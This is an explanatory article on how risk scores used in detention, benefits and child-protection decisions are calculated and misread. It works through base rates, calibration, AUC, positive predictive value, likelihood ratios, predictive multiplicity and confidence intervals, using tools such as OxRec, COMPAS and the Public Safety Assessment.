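# AI risk scores in decisions on liberty, benefits and child removal: how officials over-trust them and how their uncertainty should be reported

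## What a risk score is and which decisions use one

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely some event is in one person's case, given as a probability, a rank or a category. The model is usually a statistical formula fitted to the records of thousands of earlier cases. Courts and probation services use risk scores to judge whether a defendant or prisoner will offend again. Benefit agencies use them to pick out claims that may contain errors or fraud, and child protection agencies use them to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

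The formula can be simple. OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, is a weighted sum of thirteen answers. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) classes it as a high-risk AI system under the European Union's AI Act. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch probation services adopted it in 2018 and use it more than 43,500 times a year. Its developers published the formula, so anyone can trace how it turns a person's record into a score.

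### One record, three outputs

Take an invented man, Ruben, who is about to leave a Dutch prison. A probation officer fills in thirteen items about him, among them his age, sex, earlier violent convictions, schooling, work, income, neighbourhood and any misuse of drugs. Each answer carries a weight. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the total and being a woman takes off 1.364. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the formula that turns the total into a chance of violent reoffending within two years of release:

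$$\text{risk} = 1 - 0.7810^{\exp(0.7644 \times T)}$$

T is the sum of the weights minus a small constant. If Ruben's T is 0.137, the formula gives 24%. Without the drug misuse, it would give 18%. For a woman whose other answers were all the same as his, it would give 9%.

The 24% means that, of a hundred people with the same answers as Ruben, about 24 are expected to have a new violent offence on record within two years. It does not show whether Ruben will be one of them, or how serious his offence would be. It also does not reflect anything the form leaves out, such as a threat he made last week or a reconciliation with his family.

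An agency can instead rank everyone it has assessed by estimated risk, divide the list into twenty equal groups and report each person's group as the score. If Ruben is in the seventeenth group, his score is 17 out of 20. A reader learns from this only that about 80% of the people on the list scored lower than his group and 15% scored higher. Ruben will very probably not reoffend if 2 in 100 people on the list do, but he may well if 60 in 100 do.

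Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to give child protection cases a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the reports that the county receives (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). In their test data, about 55% of the cases with a score of 20 led to the child being placed outside the home within two years. The other 45% or so did not, so a lawyer or parent who read 20 out of 20 as near-certainty would often be wrong.

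A rank also depends on who else is on the list. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe and widely used in American criminal justice, ranks people from 1 to 10 against a "norm group" that each agency selects. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) warns that a low rank may not mean a low risk of violence if the norm group consists of very violent offenders. An agency can greatly reduce this problem by printing the observed rate of the predicted outcome beside the rank. In a validation study of COMPAS for probation, New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) reported that rearrest rates rose from 9.1% at rank 1 to 64.1% at rank 10.

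The third output is a one-word label. On OxRec's scale for violence, a chance below 10% is "low", 10% to 30% is "medium" and anything above is "high", so Ruben's 24% is "medium". For reoffending of any kind, the boundaries are 30% and 50%, and the same 24% would be "low". A judge who reads only "medium" cannot tell whether the chance is 11% or 29%, or which outcome the label refers to. PATTERN, the tool used in American federal prisons, has different boundaries for men and women. Under the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, twenty points on the violence scale make a man "low" and a woman "high".

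### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

Whether 24% is a lot depends on the base rate, the share of all assessed people to whom the event happens. Fazel and colleagues followed 9,072 people after their release from Dutch prisons. Within two years, 16% had reoffended violently and 44% had reoffended in some way. Ruben's 24% is therefore one and a half times the base rate for violence. If it were his chance of any reoffending, it would be far below the base rate.

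Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. The Inspectorate illustrates it with a model that gives each of 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending. If about 20 of them reoffend, the model is well calibrated for that group. If only 10 do, it has overstated their risk by a factor of two.

Discrimination, which in this context has nothing to do with unfair treatment, is how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Draw at random one person who reoffended and one who did not; the AUC is the chance that the reoffender has the higher score. A coin would achieve 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. For a small example, imagine five released prisoners:

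- The two who reoffend had scores of 80% and 40%.
- The three who do not had scores of 50%, 20% and 10%.

These five people make six pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six (the exception is 40% against 50%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The percentages are also right on average, because they add up to 200%, or two expected reoffenders, and two people reoffended.

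Halving every score leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but the scores then add up to only one expected reoffender instead of two. A model can therefore rank people well and still give the wrong percentages, and even a perfect AUC does not rule out this error.

Researchers saw this happen when they tested OxRec in the Netherlands and in England. Applied to Dutch records, the Swedish formula ranked people moderately well, with an AUC of 0.68 for violence among released prisoners, but it predicted far more reoffending than occurred, because reoffending is less common in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Fazel and colleagues corrected the percentages by adjusting the formula's baseline and scale, which does not change the order of people within each group. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an AUC of 0.71 among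 1,770 people, but the actual risk was two to three times the prediction. Much of that gap arose because the English study counted people whom the police only suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish study had counted only convictions.

The adjectives authors use for an AUC are unreliable. Fazel and colleagues call 0.68 "moderate", but it is "limited" on the scale the Inspectorate uses. An AUC also does not give the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome (the positive predictive value), or how many times more often people who have the outcome are flagged than people who do not (the likelihood ratio).

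### Four things called a "confidence score"

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to its own output. The term covers very different quantities. Only a probability can be read as a chance, though most people read any confidence score that way. Ruben's 24% is a predicted probability of a future event, so if the system is well calibrated, a reader may take it as a 24% chance that the event will happen.

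A face recognition system produces a similarity score. In the protocol for a 2002 test of such systems, the American standards institute NIST defined this score as "a measure of the sameness of identity" of the people in two images, and required only that pictures of the same person get a large number. The definition does not tie scores to how often matches are correct. London's Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. A score of 0.64 means that the two images are similar enough to trigger an alert, not that there is a 64% chance that the passer-by is the wanted person. After an alert, an officer must assess the match before deciding whether to engage with the person, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces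 in England and Wales.

The way a system displays a score can make it hard to see that the score is not a probability. An expert declaration made available by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defense lawyers, describes some systems that print "Match 96.03%" and others that print a whole number, such as 535, out of an unknown total. It also describes a New York police system that returns 200 or more candidates for one search. At most one of those candidates is the person in the picture, so if several have scores above 90%, the scores cannot be the probabilities of a match.

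Benefit agencies use another kind of number when they compare databases. Suppose Ruben claims a benefit after his release, and the tax office has a wage record for someone with his surname and date of birth but a different address. Matching software can grade the link between the two records by how many details agree. A strong grade is evidence that both records belong to Ruben. It does not establish that the agency has overpaid him, since he may have earned the wages before his claim began.

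The last kind is a language model's expressed certainty about its own answer. Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia caution in Salon that such a model's answers usually sound confident even when they are wrong.

### Three kinds of decision

| Decision | Who sees the score | What it predicts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention, sentencing and parole | A judge, or a probation officer who advises the prosecutor and the court | A missed court date, a new arrest, or reoffending within a set period | Release, conditions on release, detention, a prison sentence, early release |
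| Stopping or reclaiming benefits | Usually a caseworker or fraud investigator | An error, overpayment or fraud in a claim | A review, a stopped payment, a demand for repayment |
| Investigating a family or removing a child | In Allegheny County, the call screener and supervisor | Court-ordered placement outside the home within two years | An investigation, and removal only after further decisions |

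Before trial, many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on nine factors. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* describes two scales from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a separate flag for violence. Chohlas-Wood explains in a report for the Brookings Institution that a local framework converts the scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge may disregard. In the Netherlands, a probation officer sees OxRec's percentages and categories, adopts them or gives reasons for departing from them, and writes advice that the prosecutor and judge may use.

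Allegheny County uses the score to help decide whether to investigate a call. The call screener normally sees the number. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screen instead shows "high-risk protocol", and the software sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. Supervisors regularly override it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, nor does any caseworker who later decides whether to seek the child's removal.

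Most of the events in the table's third column are ones that officials record, and some are officials' own decisions. A court orders a placement, so a model that predicts placements is partly predicting what the authorities will do. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this concern as valid. They compared the scores with hospital data and found that the odds of a later medical visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children with a high-risk referral as for the others. This is somewhat reassuring, although an injury, like a placement, is not the same thing as abuse.

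Public descriptions tend to blur this distinction by naming a more serious event than the one in the model's data. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Chohlas-Wood writes that the Public Safety Assessment predicts new convictions, but *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the project that supports the tool's use, lists new arrests among the predicted outcomes, and many arrests never lead to a conviction.

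Lungu and Johnson summarize the general problem: "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties." The question for all three kinds of decision is when officials treat an estimate as a fact, and how that harms the people they decide about. This can happen when a label replaces the percentage, when software fills in the decision in advance, or when an official accepts the output without checking it enough, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

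Any such drawback has to be weighed against what officials do without a score. The Department of Human Services reports that before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, although those risk levels come from the tool itself. Evidence from the courts does not depend on a tool's scores. In one American jurisdiction that Chohlas-Wood cites, some judges released roughly 50% of defendants before trial and others almost 90%.

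## How often a high-risk flag is correct

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a high-risk flag is the share of flagged people who go on to have the predicted outcome. For violence by people awaiting trial, the PPV is usually far below one half, even when the tool works as well as such tools normally do. Few defendants are violent in the months before their trial, so a small error rate among the many nonviolent defendants produces more flags than a good hit rate among the few violent ones. The same arithmetic applies to flags for benefit fraud and child abuse.

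### Ten thousand defendants

Suppose courts release 10,000 defendants before trial and the police later arrest 300 of them for a violent offence, a base rate of 3%. A tool flags 40% of those 300 people as high-risk and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,700.

| | New arrest for violence | No such arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 970 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 8,730 | 8,910 |
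| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,090 flags, 120 are right and 970 are wrong, so the PPV is 11%. The 40% is the tool's hit rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, and the 10% is its false positive rate. The hit rate divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 4, which means that people who will have a violent arrest are four times as likely to be flagged as people who will not.

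The likelihood ratio is useful because of what it does to odds. Among all 10,000 defendants, the odds of a violent arrest are 300 to 9,700, or about 1 to 32. Among the flagged they are 120 to 970, or about 1 to 8. The flag has multiplied the odds by four. This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. With V for a violent arrest and F for a flag:

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(\text{not } V \mid F)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(F \mid V)}{P(F \mid \text{not } V)}$$

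The odds after the flag (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. This follows from two shares of all defendants. Those with both a flag and a violent arrest make up 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, and those with a flag but no violent arrest make up 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.097. Dividing the first share by the second gives odds of 0.124, which is a probability of 0.124/1.124, or 11%.

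### Two ways to misread the flag

The tool flags 40% of the people who will be arrested for a violent offence, but only 11% of the people it flags will have such an arrest. These two figures are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool wrongly flags just 10% of defendants who will not have such an arrest, and a judge might mistakenly conclude that 90% of flags are correct, when only 11% are.

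The gap can be even wider with a better tool. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* reports a hit rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 6%, a likelihood ratio of about 10, for OxMIV, a web calculator for the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Its PPV is still 11% because few of the people assessed commit a violent crime (the figures imply a base rate of about 1%).

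Like Ruben's 24%, a flag describes a group of similar people, so it is also a mistake to read it as a finding about the particular defendant. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* reports that 8.6% to 11% of people whom the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) flags for violence had a new violent arrest within six months of release. NACDL adds that the score "provides no information about how a specific individual will behave", which is too strong. If a judge knows nothing else about a flagged defendant, 11% is a better estimate of his risk than 3%. But the flag cannot show whether he is one of the 120 flagged people with a new violent arrest or one of the 970 without one.

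*Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) raises the possibility that violence is partly random even at the level of the individual, so that if the same months could be repeated, different patients would offend. That would limit how accurate any tool or psychiatrist could be.

### The likelihood ratio wall

How good would a tool have to be for its flag to be right half the time? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, answers this by rearranging the formula. To reach a PPV of α when the base rate is π, a tool needs a likelihood ratio (LR) of at least

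$$LR \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

For a PPV of 50%, the first fraction is 1, so the required ratio equals the odds against the event. At a base rate of 3%, those odds are 97/3, or about 32. The tool in the example would have to cut its false flags from 970 to 120 without losing any correct flags.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% PPV | Ratio needed for 50% PPV | Ratio needed for 75% PPV | PPV when the ratio is 4 |
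|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 | 17% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 | 11% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 | 8% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 4% |

Pollanen puts the ratio that current tools achieve at between about 2 and 6. He acknowledges that the formula is standard in medicine; he adds a comparison of the ratio that tools achieve with the ratio that detention decisions would need. He uses 50% as an analogy to the legal standard of "more likely than not", but doesn't argue that detention law requires it.

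Pollanen's own estimate comes from COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. On these data, the "high" label for violence had a hit rate of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). Since 17.3% of the people had a new violent arrest, the PPV was 47%. Pollanen calculates that, with the same ratio, the PPV would be 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%.

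Even the 47% is probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's two-year files, including the one on violence. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended. In the file on reoffending of any kind, correcting this lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and the PPV of a medium or high score from 61% to 52%. The false positive rate does not change and the hit rate hardly does, so the likelihood ratio stays at about 1.9, and the PPV falls because the base rate is lower. This suggests that Pollanen's likelihood ratio of 4.3, on which his projections rest, is sounder than his 47%.

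The ratio also depends on which scores count as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts both medium and high scores, which for violence gives a ratio of only 1.89 and a PPV of 20%.

Results from the PSA, a newer tool, are no better:

- Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. New violent arrests or charges followed in 12.7% of the 1,388 cases with a violence flag and in 4.7% of the 9,484 without one. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, where a PPV of 50% would have required more than 16.
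- In Harris County, Texas, the rates of new violent arrest were 10.2% with the flag and 3.6% without it, according to APPR's *PSA Research*.
- In Cook County, Illinois, they were 1% and 0.5%, according to a bond fund director whom The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* quotes. The flag there went with a doubled risk and was still wrong 99 times in 100.

Pollanen's usual range for the base rate, 2% to 5%, is a little low for some places. APPR lists 7% in Fulton County, Georgia, and 8.3% in Pierce County, Washington. Even at 8.3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of 11 for half its flags to be correct.

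### What arrest records leave out

All these figures describe people whom a court released. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the base rate among all defendants is higher than the recorded rate.

Pollanen considers this the best objection to his argument. He claims that it makes his analysis conservative, but it actually weakens his case, because a higher base rate lowers the ratio that a tool needs. His numerical reply is better: if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required ratio would still be about 16. He also cites a study in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point, though borderline defendants are not those every judge would detain.

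According to Buchanan, a tool looks less accurate in a group already selected on the traits it uses. For example, a criminal record predicts little in a group where everyone has one. The likelihood ratio might therefore also be higher among all defendants than among those released.

These points leave open whether a flag works well for defendants whose records are so extreme that courts nearly always detain them. But they do not justify using it on the kind of defendant courts often release, because those defendants' outcomes are on record.

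An arrest is also an imperfect sign of violence. If the police catch only half of the violent defendants, and are no more likely to catch the flagged ones than the others, then 120 of the 970 flags that look wrong in the example are actually correct, and the true PPV is 22%. Arrests of innocent people, by contrast, make the measured PPV too high.

The PPV of a high-risk flag depends heavily on how violence is defined. Buchanan's figures for a psychiatric tool include a hit rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 37%. For self-reported violence, which has a base rate of 17% over a year, these rates imply a PPV of about 29%. For assaults that involve a weapon or serious injury, which have a base rate of 3.6% over six months, the PPV is about 7%. Unrecorded violence probably includes many minor incidents, so counting it strengthens the case for offering a flagged person treatment or supervision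 much more than the case for detaining them to prevent a grave crime.

### Why the AUC hides the problem and recalibration cannot cure it

Validation studies usually report the AUC, which does not reflect how common the outcome is because it compares pairs made up of one person who has the outcome and one who does not. If 3,000 of the 10,000 defendants had a violent arrest instead of 300, and the hit rate and false positive rate stayed the same, the tool would make 1,200 correct flags and 700 wrong ones. The PPV would rise from 11% to 63% with no change in the AUC. Pollanen estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, the PPV is roughly 70% if half of the people have the outcome, 25% if a tenth do and 10% if 3% do.

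High-risk flags are therefore correct much more often when the outcome is common. APPR reports that in New Jersey, 53% of released defendants with the PSA's top score for new crime faced a new charge of any kind, compared with 9% of those with the bottom score. Severson and colleagues found corresponding rates of 40.4% and 8% in New Mexico.

Longer follow-up also makes a high-risk flag more likely to prove correct. Fazel, Singh and colleagues reviewed studies of tools that predict violent, sexual and other offending, covering 24,827 people followed for an average of about four years. Among people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% offended violently. *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, a National Elf Service summary, calls this no better than chance, which wrongly treats chance as 50%. Flags assigned at random would have a PPV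 equal to the base rate, which must have been well below 41% because only 9% of the people rated as low risk offended violently.

The evidence on sexual offending is less consistent. The PPV in the same review was 23%, but Hanson, Lee and Thornton conclude in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* that evaluators can identify a group with a high and enduring risk "with reasonable accuracy".

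Results like these support using scores in decisions that depend on the risk of any new offence, such as how closely to supervise someone, and perhaps in decisions about risk many years ahead. They do not help a judge who must decide whether a defendant will be violent before trial, and a PPV for "any new offence" is misleading if read as a PPV for violence.

Recalibration corrected OxRec's percentages for Dutch prisoners, but it does not make a high-risk flag correct more often. If the tool in the example had given its 1,090 flagged defendants a 50% chance of violence, recalibration would replace the 50% with 11%, and the judge would no longer see a false number. But the same 1,090 people would be above the corresponding cut-off, and the same 120 of them would have a violent arrest. Pollanen proves that this holds for every rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order: the hit rate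 and the false positive rate stay the same at matching cut-offs, so the likelihood ratio does too.

A higher cut-off can raise the ratio, but Pollanen argues that for a tool like the PSA the cut-off would have to be so high that the flag would miss most of the violent defendants. New information about people could also raise the ratio, but he doubts that criminal records, which researchers have already studied extensively, contain enough new information, and he opposes more intrusive data collection as a remedy.

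### How heavier policing can lower the PPV

Pollanen also models how policing could make a flag less reliable for one group than for another. In the model, 3% of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods will be violent. The tool checks for ten markers, such as earlier arrests and pending charges, and flags anyone who has enough of them. Violent defendants collect markers at the same rate in both neighbourhoods. But each marker appears in 15% of harmless defendants in the lightly policed neighbourhood and 35% in the heavily policed one, because the police there stop and arrest more people.

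The hit rate is 62.4% in both neighbourhoods, but the false positive rate is 1.1% under light policing and 14.8% under heavy policing. As a result, the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) is 64% under light policing and 11% under heavy policing. The difference in each marker compounds because a flag requires several markers at once. Pollanen proves that the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially as a tool counts more markers.

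The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A PPV of 64% at a 3% base rate requires a likelihood ratio of 57, about ten times what real tools achieve, so the example starts from an unrealistically good flag. Although the example allows for some correlation between markers, the proof treats them as independent. It also assumes that heavy policing adds no markers to the records of violent people. When Pollanen relaxes that assumption somewhat, the gap in PPV shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold.

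The assumption of equal base rates matters most when the model is applied to real data. In Broward County, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. Pollanen offers these figures to illustrate his model, not as proof that policing caused the differences. In ProPublica's counts, the likelihood ratio for violence was lower for Black defendants (1.62) than for white defendants (2.03), as the model predicts. But the PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants (21% against 17%) because their recorded rate of new violent arrests was higher. Arrest data alone cannot show how much of that difference in arrest rates is due to behaviour and how much to policing.

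Findings elsewhere are mixed. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson report that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants in that New Mexico county. Studies of two Washington state counties, summarised by APPR, found no significant racial differences in how well the PSA predicts.

### The number needed to detain

If a court detained everyone flagged by the tool in the example, it would hold 1,090 people to prevent 120 violent arrests, or about nine people for each arrest prevented. This figure, 1 divided by the PPV, is the number needed to detain. Buchanan used it for psychiatric patients in 2008 and showed that a better tool helps little when violence is rare. At a base rate of 3.6%, raising the hit rate by a fifth lowered the number only from 15 to 13. Pollanen calculates that for defendants, with a likelihood ratio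 of 4, the number is 6 at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%. He wants risk reports to include the number beside the flag.

The calculation assumes that detention prevents the offence. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain why that is not a safe assumption about any intervention. They divide defendants by what would happen with and without cash bail:

- Some would have no new arrest either way.
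- Some would have one either way.
- Some would have one only if the judge did not impose bail.
- Some would have one only if the judge did, because the intervention backfired.

The number needed to detain is calculated as if detention would stop every flagged person who would otherwise offend. If detention prevented only half of the 120 violent arrests and only delayed the rest, the court would have to hold 18 people for each arrest it prevented. If time in jail led some people to commit offences they would not otherwise have committed, the number would be higher still.

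A flag that is correct 11% of the time is still informative. In the example, flagged defendants are more than five times as likely to be arrested for violence as unflagged ones (11% against 2%). Desmarais and colleagues similarly argue that pretrial assessments do predict violence before trial, which some critics consider too rare for valid prediction, and that statistical predictions are generally more accurate than unaided human judgement. This is compatible with Pollanen's result, because a tool can identify a group with a clearly higher risk even though most people in the group are harmless.

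Whether such a flag is good enough depends on what it triggers. A weekly phone call would be a small burden on the 970 wrongly flagged people and would reach 40% of the defendants who are going to be violent. Detention would deprive all 970 of their liberty. Pollanen therefore limits his conclusion to detention and similar decisions, and does not rule out using the same predictions for measures that leave people free.

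The absence of a flag adds very little information. In the example, 98% of unflagged defendants have no new violent arrest, compared with 97% of all defendants.

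## Errors in the percentage, and what labels and thresholds hide

Ruben's 24% can be wrong because researchers followed too few people, because those people were unlike him, because an officer filled in the form differently, or because the software has a fault. Some reports print a confidence interval beside the percentage, but that range accounts only for the limited number of people in the study.

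### What a confidence interval covers

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reproduce results for 618 offenders whom researchers followed for up to ten years. All nine people in the top category were violent again. That is a rate of 100%, but it would be rash to tell a tenth person in the category that he is certain to offend. (A tool that Illinois used in child protection did print scores of 100%.)

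A 95% confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. If we sampled the same population repeatedly and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the group's true rate. For the nine people, the interval runs from 70% to 100%. Larger samples give narrower intervals. If 14 of 107 people reoffend, the interval around 13% runs from 8% to 21%, and if 13,000 of 100,000 do, it runs from 12.8% to 13.2%.

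| VRAG category | People | Violent again | Rate | Interval from this category alone | Interval from a curve through all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 66–80% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% |

For the last column, Imrey and Dawid fitted a smooth curve to all nine categories, so the estimate for each category also uses data from the others. This makes the intervals narrower, but they are trustworthy only if the curve has the right shape. In the top category, the interval excludes the observed 100%. That could be chance, since nine out of nine would happen nearly one time in five if the true rate were 83%, but nine people are too few to tell whether it was.

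Intervals are also too narrow when researchers calculate them from the same records they used to choose and weight the questions, because the formula fits the people in those records better than it will fit anyone else.

### Errors outside the interval

OxRec's large Swedish sample left little room for chance variation, but its percentages were still far off in the Netherlands and England. An interval calculated from Swedish data describes only Swedish prisoners, however large the sample. Imrey and Dawid recommend gathering new evidence even when a tool moves between cities and the countryside.

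A risk percentage can become inaccurate as reoffending rates change. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports return rates for people released from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Of the 8,177 people released from 2010 to 2014, 44% returned to prison for a new crime within five years, compared with 29% of the 1,881 released in 2019. A tool calibrated to the earlier rate would have overstated the 2019 group's risk by about half, even though the confidence interval around that rate was only about 43% to 45%.

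RisCanvi's own training data are often out of date, because staff have to establish by hand who reoffended. The data are also about one-seventeenth the size of the set that Singh and Castillo assembled. Among people released in 2019, the tool missed 84% of those who returned to prison. It classified 71.5% of people correctly overall, but predicting that nobody would return would have been correct for about 71%. The tool wrongly flagged just 5% of those who stayed out, which suggests that a high cut-off, and not only old data, may explain why it missed so many.

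**Changed or mistaken inputs.** Drug misuse raises Ruben's chance from 18% to 24%. Suppose the researchers counted only diagnosed disorders as drug misuse, but his probation officer ticks the box because he occasionally uses cannabis. His score then rises by six percentage points for something the original study didn't count. Records can also contain plain mistakes, and Singh and Castillo cite press investigations of cases in which these contributed to refusals of parole.

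Some critics of risk tools add that two assessors may score the same person differently. Imrey and Dawid reply that assessors in the original studies also varied in their scoring, so the published rates already reflect this. Their reply holds only if officers in practice are about as careful as those assessors and apply the same definitions.

**Missing variables.** OxRec's form has no question about whether a prisoner has reconciled with his family. If 10,000 people had Ruben's score of 24%, half of them might have reconciled and have a 12% chance of violence, while the rest had a 36% chance. 24% would be the correct average, and the interval around it would be narrow, about 23% to 25%, but nobody in the group would have a chance inside that interval.

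**Risk scores predict recorded outcomes, which can differ from what people did.** If only two in three violent men end up in the records, a recorded rate of 24% means a real rate of 36%. RisCanvi counts people who start serving a prison sentence for a new crime. Singh and Castillo prefer this to counting arrests, partly because a court has examined the case, but it leaves out every crime that does not end in prison. A return to prison can also mislead, because slow courts sometimes send people back for something they did before their first sentence.

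**Software faults.** OxRec's formula subtracts points for being a woman. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, a woman whose other answers matched Ruben's would get 54% instead of 9%. The result would look just as precise, and an interval copied from the original study would be just as narrow. The Dutch Inspectorate found faults in the Netherlands' use of OxRec.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

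Developers with perfect data would still have to choose between models. Suppose two models each misjudge 30 of the same 100 people. They could agree about everyone, if they misjudge the same 30, or disagree about as many as 60, if their errors don't overlap. Both are 70% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but the choice determines the prediction for everyone they disagree about. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

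Singh and Castillo used RisCanvi's data to measure how often similarly accurate scales give the same person different predictions. They searched for simple points scales and kept 78 whose error was within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed little between groups. They then applied these scales to the people released in 2019. Two scales drawn at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the other 30% or so were close to the cut-off. The predictions matched this often even though the weights for each question varied considerably between scales.

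Agreement could have been much lower. If r out of K models misjudge a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly over everyone. From this, Singh and Castillo derive a minimum for the average agreement:

$$\text{agreement} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Here μ is the average number of models that misclassify a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For 78 models that each misclassify 30% of people, μ is 23.4, δ is 0.4 and the minimum is about 57%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models mostly misclassify the same people. This suggests that a person's result depends little on which model is used, but it doesn't show that the result is accurate, because models trained on the same records share the errors in those records.

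The 91% probably overstates how much models agree in general. Singh and Castillo included only scales on which a worse answer can never lower the score, and they suggest that such restrictions may help explain why earlier studies, some of them on COMPAS data, found more disagreement. The figure also measures agreement on yes-or-no predictions, so two models that gave Ruben 22% and 38% would count as agreeing if the cut-off were 50%.

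The problem occurs in medicine as well as in prisons. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance made conflicting predictions for the same patient. More powerful models conflicted less, because they were more accurate.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which they argue would help providers comply with the Act. The ratio is the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority about that person. If 60 of 78 models put Ruben below the cut-off and 18 put him above it, his ratio is 18/78, or 23%. An even split gives the maximum, 50%.

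The ratio depends on how developers build the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues made artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes as random as a coin toss. Models trained on one fixed sample missed much of the conflict, whereas 200 models trained on random resamples of that sample found close to the right amount. They also count a model as comparable if its accuracy is within ten percentage points of the best, which is generous. In their test on American census data, a model that was right 68% of the time could be included with one that was right 78% of the time, so some of the conflict came from worse models.

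### Does a group's rate have a margin of error for one person?

Ruben might ask how far his own chance could be from 24%. Hart, Michie and Cooke addressed this question for the VRAG in 2007. In category 5, where 35% of people were violent again, they put the interval for the group at 27% to 44% and the interval for any one member at 3% to 91%. They concluded that such wide margins made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

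They used Wilson's formula, a standard interval for a proportion:

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

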